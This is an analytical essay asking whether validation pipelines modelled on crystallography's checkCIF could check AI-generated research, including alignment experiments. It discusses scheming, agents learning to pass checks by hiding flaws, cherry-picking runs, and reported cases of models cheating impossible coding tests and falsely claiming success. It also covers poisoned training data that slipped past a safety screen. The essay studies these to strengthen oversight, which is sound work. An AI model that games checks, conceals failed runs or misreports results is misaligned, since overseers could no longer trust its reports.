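AI systems already produce enough research to make this a practical question. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that writes complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

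The agents' success rates are rising quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

### Few experts, many claims

Crystallography's record supports the first step fairly well. About three full-time editors could process a year's new entries in the Cambridge Structural Database. In the easier part of the database, the Prague team confirmed errors in only about one structure in 450.

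But the editors do only a small part of the expert work. Every structure also has an author, who chose the model and answered the alerts, so the number of people answering alerts grew with the number of structures. If an AI agent runs a hundred experiments overnight, there are no human authors to ask, so either the agent or its overseers must answer the alerts.

Crystallographers' own work also kept the share of correct submissions high. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the effort of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of this effort without making verification comparably easier. Crystallographers still had to grow a crystal and measure it. The database's low error rate is therefore partly due to work done before any file reached checkCIF.

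Agents can take over part of the author's role if they have to answer alerts with evidence, such as a repeated run or a missing file. A program can then confirm that the run took place and recalculate its result. A filter would also save a lot of reading at today's success rates. If 46% of the results that agents submit are sound, the cost formula gives 2.2 expert reviews per sound result with no filter, and 1.1 with a filter that catches 90% of the failures and rejects 5% of the successes. (This is rough, because agents may report some of their failures honestly.)

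The base rate would vary a lot between kinds of work, so overseers would need to measure error rates separately for each. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) also highlights this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*.

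### Why the pipeline worked

The second step rests on comparisons within the field's history, because nobody has run an experiment in which some crystallographers deposited their data and others didn't. These comparisons mostly support the step, because the checks worked less well wherever one of the features was missing.

| Missing feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Machine-readable claims | Before the CIF, co-editors checked structures by hand and could not keep up |
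| Raw data | The CCDC found paper-mill entries without reflections especially hard to assess |
| Tight physical constraints | Four models of one pigment fitted the same powder pattern and passed checkCIF |
| A complete reference database | Known disordered compounds looked new |
| Independent checkers | The A-Lab's software confirmed predictions that outside chemists later disputed |

The list leaves out uniformity, which may matter just as much. checkCIF can apply the same tests across a whole field because every structure report has the same parts. AI research could have every feature on the list and still need new tests for almost every paper.

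A true discovery can also appear to violate physical law. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for periodic crystals. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) recounts that other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. The material turned out to be quasi-periodic, meaning its atoms follow an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

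Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it conflicted with the training data. A validation pipeline is better suited to such cases, because an alert calls for an explanation and leaves the decision to an expert. But Shechtman could not have described the new material in an ordinary structure report, because such reports start with a repeating unit cell. A standard format for AI research would similarly make some claims hard to submit, possibly the most original ones.

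### Three kinds of claim

Whether AI research can acquire these features depends on what it claims. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they look at a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, they can only think about a claim and argue over it. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak one with conceptual research.

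The table compares a crystal structure with an invented machine-learning result and an invented conceptual claim.

| | Crystal structure | "This penalty cuts a model's rate of cheating on coding tests from 12% to 7%" | "A model that is honest in tests will stay honest when it is more capable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable form | CIF | Code, settings and scores | Only a map of the argument |
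| Raw data | Reflections | Training logs and every test answer | Related experiments, none of them decisive |
| Constraints on the answer | Physics and over a million known structures | Arithmetic and results from similar runs | Few that experts agree on |
| Independent check | Refine the model again from the data | Train the model again | Ask someone else |

A machine-learning result is in one respect easier to check than a crystal structure. The whole experiment takes place on computers, so researchers can deposit the exact code, the data and every output, whereas a crystal may have decomposed by the time someone doubts the structure. However, commercial secrecy may prevent a public archive, and then only approved auditors could run new tests on old results.

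The constraints on results are also much weaker in AI research. A carbon–oxygen bond of 1.56 ångströms is suspicious in almost any molecule, but no law makes a cheating rate of 7% suspicious. Retraining a model to check a result also costs as much as training it the first time, whereas a program can recalculate an R factor from the reflections for a tiny fraction of the cost of the experiment.

Bisht and colleagues argue that autonomous research becomes harder as feedback on errors becomes slower and less complete. A proof checker responds within seconds. An energy calculation for a new material takes hours and only approximates its stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months and produce results that still need interpreting. *RSI for Science* likewise describes the tests available in empirical science as noisy, delayed, costly and sometimes destructive. Most machine-learning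 experiments fall between proof checking and materials research. They give relatively fast answers about the tested model and tasks, but much less information about other models and situations.

The conceptual claim lacks nearly all the features that helped crystallographers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute classify such judgements as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They are especially concerned about combining many research results into one overall safety assessment.

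Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The reviewer then reads ten papers, each of which halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. The reviewer still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the risk returns to 50%. The overall risk is then

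0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times the first estimate, although every paper may report its own experiment correctly. Tests that examine one paper at a time would not reveal the problem.

Independent review is also harder to arrange. Researchers did not write the PLATON tests that checked their own structures, but an AI reviewer may share training data, or even the underlying model, with the AI author. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* distinguishes between adding opinions and adding independent evidence. A second model that reads the same record adds little, while an agent that repeats the analysis from the raw data adds more. An experiment that separates two explanations can change people's minds.

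### Blueprints

Ma proposes making more research machine-readable through blueprints. A blueprint is a file that accompanies a paper and maps its argument as a network. The network has seven types of item, including claims, evidence, assumptions and risks, and five types of link, such as "supports" and "contradicts". The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide long Lean proofs into small parts. An author would record the structure of the argument once, so that every later reader could inspect one part without reconstructing the rest.

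About a dozen automated rules then check for suspicious patterns, such as a claim that the author has marked as supported but that has nothing supporting it. The rules issue warnings and never block a blueprint, so a reviewer decides what each warning means. The reviewer can also attach a risk to a claim, and the author has to address it or change the claim's status.

This closely resembles the process in crystallography, where a program checks the CIF and raises alerts, and experts settle them. In the ten-paper example, a blueprint could link all the papers to the theory they share, and a program could warn that the conclusion depends on it. But someone has to notice and record the shared assumption first, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these connections to be unknown.

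The blueprint rules are also much weaker than checkCIF's current tests. They resemble the simple consistency checks that came before PLATON, because nobody can calculate from a network of sentences whether the evidence supports the claim. Ma accepts that authors could hide the difficult part of an argument inside one vague item or fabricate a plausible blueprint. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time or help them find errors.

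*Recursive Oversight Decomposition*, a 2026 proposal, also shifts the overseer's attention from the final result to how its evidence is broken into parts. It would require each decomposition to meet explicit standards of completeness, partly to expose hidden assumptions, and would combine several decompositions to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. It describes planned experiments in formal mathematics and biology but reports no results.

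### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith suggests that when a claim is hard to check, we can also evaluate whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can examine its contents (output-focused evaluation) or ask who wrote it and how (process-focused evaluation). Most people use some of each.

checkCIF is almost entirely output-focused. Crystallographers add some evidence about the process when they ask for the original images or the recipe, or give more trust to a colleague with a long record of good structures. They can usually assume that a colleague is trying to get the structure right. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, which might have learned to produce whatever reviewers approve of.

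For AI systems, process-focused evaluation means predicting how a system that does well on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't. Researchers can study its behaviour in many settings and look for evidence inside the model. A validation pipeline could add a long record of each agent's errors on checkable experiments. But an agent that reports training results accurately may still reason badly about future models. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can directly measure whether good performance carries over to the harder task without some way to judge that task.

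Carlsmith's answer is to automate empirical alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. This order seems sensible, since a pipeline is most likely to work on empirical research. The proposal supports the argument's third step for many machine-learning experiments, but it offers only a research plan for conceptual claims.

### When the producer is more capable or learns the check

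A weak checker can judge a much stronger producer if the answer comes from an independent source. CASP's assessors didn't need to predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold did, because laboratories supplied the true structures. Recalculating an R factor also gives the same result whether a student or an AI system built the model. Similarly, Lean's kernel can check a proof that no person could have found.

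Capability matters more when the checker has to anticipate the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under test that researchers are looking for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Once someone has noticed the mistake, a program can search every later submission for similar names, but a person or another AI system has to spot the first case.

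Training on the verdict creates a different problem. Suppose an AI agent produces 1,000 results, of which 500 are sound, 450 have flaws that a check always detects, and 50 have flaws that it never detects. The check catches 90% of the unsound results. It passes 550 results, of which 50, or 9%, are unsound.

Now suppose developers reward the agent for passing the check. The agent can remove a detectable flaw by fixing the work or by changing the flaw into one the check misses. If it does each half the time, the outcome is as follows.

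| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results | 500 | 725 |
| Unsound results that the check detects | 450 | 0 |
| Unsound results that the check misses | 50 | 275 |
| Share of results that pass | 55% | 100% |
| Share of passing results that are unsound | 9% | 27.5% |

Training has improved the agent's work on average, but passing the check is now weaker evidence that a result is sound. Even if the agent had honestly fixed all 450 detectable flaws, the check would catch none of the remaining 50. Using a check for training can therefore be worthwhile, but the developers then need a different check to find the remaining flaws.

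The same thing can happen without any training. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* points out that an agent only has to generate many candidates and keep the ones that pass. If an unsound result has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, an agent that makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one to pass.

Bowkis and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes try to pass tests dishonestly. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers found that an AI system with enough practice against a safety screen could write training data that passed the screen and still made another model misaligned.

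Crystallographers have a milder version of this problem, because restraints can weaken the Hirshfeld test and forgers can rerun checkCIF. Their main remedies are to hold out data and to run new tests on old files.

AI developers could similarly reserve some tests for auditing, limit how often an agent sees the results, and replace any test they have used in training. They would also have to avoid using scores on the reserved tests to choose between models, because this would weaken the tests, as repeated use weakens R-free. With these precautions, the fourth step is plausible for recalculations and for tests against outside evidence, but much less so for an AI reviewer's opinion, which an agent can learn to influence.

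### Errors that surface too late

Even if AI research could meet all these conditions, the consequences of a mistake would differ. Wrong crystal structures have stayed in the literature for a decade, and crystallography survived these errors because someone could test the files again later. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on later correction is not safe for the most important claims about alignment. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe and deploys it, the harm may happen before anyone finds the error.

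A pipeline can still help if companies limit which decisions they base on its results. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* recommends specifying which decisions an agent may influence and on what evidence. For example, an agent might choose candidates for a cheap first test, while a person who can see the complete search history approves any expensive tests. Similarly, an experiment might need only to pass a pipeline to be included in a safety assessment, but people would still have to judge whether all the experiments together justify deployment. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a related case for formal methods, which reduce how much people have to oversee but leave them to decide what the right question is.

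Debate and recursive decomposition are better-known proposals for scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them, ideally by examining a single disputed step. In recursive decomposition, people and AI systems divide a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. Both methods create a new check for each question, so they can be used on claims nobody has written a test for. A pipeline covers fewer kinds of claim, but it applies the same tests every time, so people can measure its error rates over thousands of cases. The producer also can't change a recalculated number by arguing. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could judge new string theory by dividing it into small tasks, even with AI systems debating the issues for them. Bowkis and colleagues write that existing protocols have no good way to combine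 uncertain answers that depend on one another. A pipeline doesn't solve that problem either. Fixed tests could produce the alerts, and a debate could help a person settle the difficult ones.

### A deposit file for a training experiment

Suppose an AI agent runs the experiment from the earlier table. It trains a coding model with a penalty for cheating, such as altering a test to make faulty code pass. It reports that the penalty cuts cheating from 12% to 7% on 1,000 test tasks, averaged over three training runs. A deposit file could contain the following.

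| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The result, the model and the tasks it applies to |
| Limit of the claim | "We have not shown that the model cheats less on other tasks" |
| Plan | The main measure and the number of runs, sealed before training starts |
| Recipe | Code, settings, software versions and the numbers that fix each run's random choices |
| Data | The training and test tasks, or codes that identify them if they are secret |
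| List of runs | Every run the agent started, including failures |
| Raw results | Training logs, saved copies of the model, every test answer and every grade |

The limit follows a recommendation in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) to pair each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support. Li would let researchers claim that an automated laboratory made its targets by stated criteria, but not, on that evidence alone, that the products were new. If the limit were stated in a fixed field, a program could compare it with the paper's abstract, though a person or language model would have to interpret the wording.

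The computing system should write the list of runs, because the agent has a reason to leave out its failures. Programs could then test the file and return alerts like these.

| Level | Alert | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The stored answers give a cheating rate of 8.6%, not 7% | The right answer file, or a corrected claim |
| A | The program that grades the final test also set the penalty during training | New grades from a separate method |
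| B | The agent started 14 full runs with the penalty but reports three | Results from all 14 |
| B | 31 of the test tasks also appear in the training data | The result without those tasks |
| C | The three runs differ more than usual for this kind of model | More runs |
| G | The agent tested only one size of model | Nothing, if the claim is limited to that size |

The alert about unreported runs shows why the list matters. Suppose the cheating rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across identical runs. If the agent picked the best three of 14, their average would typically be about 2.5 points below the average of all 14, even if the penalty had no effect. Selection alone could explain about half of the reported drop. The agent may also have had an innocent reason for leaving out the other 11, such as a fault that ruined them, and the logs should show it.

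A program could also check that the training happened by repeating part of it. It could load a saved copy of the model, repeat the next 1% of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. It would have to allow for small numerical differences between computers. The limits for this test and for the level C alert would be guesses at first, as many of checkCIF's were, until the archive held enough runs to show what is normal.

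The conclusion could be wrong even if every alert were settled correctly. Kong and colleagues note that code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm. If the agent's code was meant to penalize cheating but accidentally penalizes long answers, the cheating rate might still fall because short answers leave less room to cheat. The file would be complete and consistent, and repeating the training would give the same result. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the code with the description or test whether a penalty on length works equally well.

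The penalty could also teach the model to cheat in ways that neither the old grading method nor the new one detects. The measured rate would then fall while the true rate stayed at 12%. People could check for this by reading a random sample of the answers that both methods passed, provided they can recognise cheating that the programs missed.

Other problems lie outside the experiment. The agent may have chosen these 1,000 tasks because an earlier project showed that the penalty worked on them, and the list of runs would not include that project. The model may also behave differently when it can tell that nobody is testing it. And no entry in the file could show whether the penalty would still work on a much more capable model, though finding that out may be the main reason for running the experiment.
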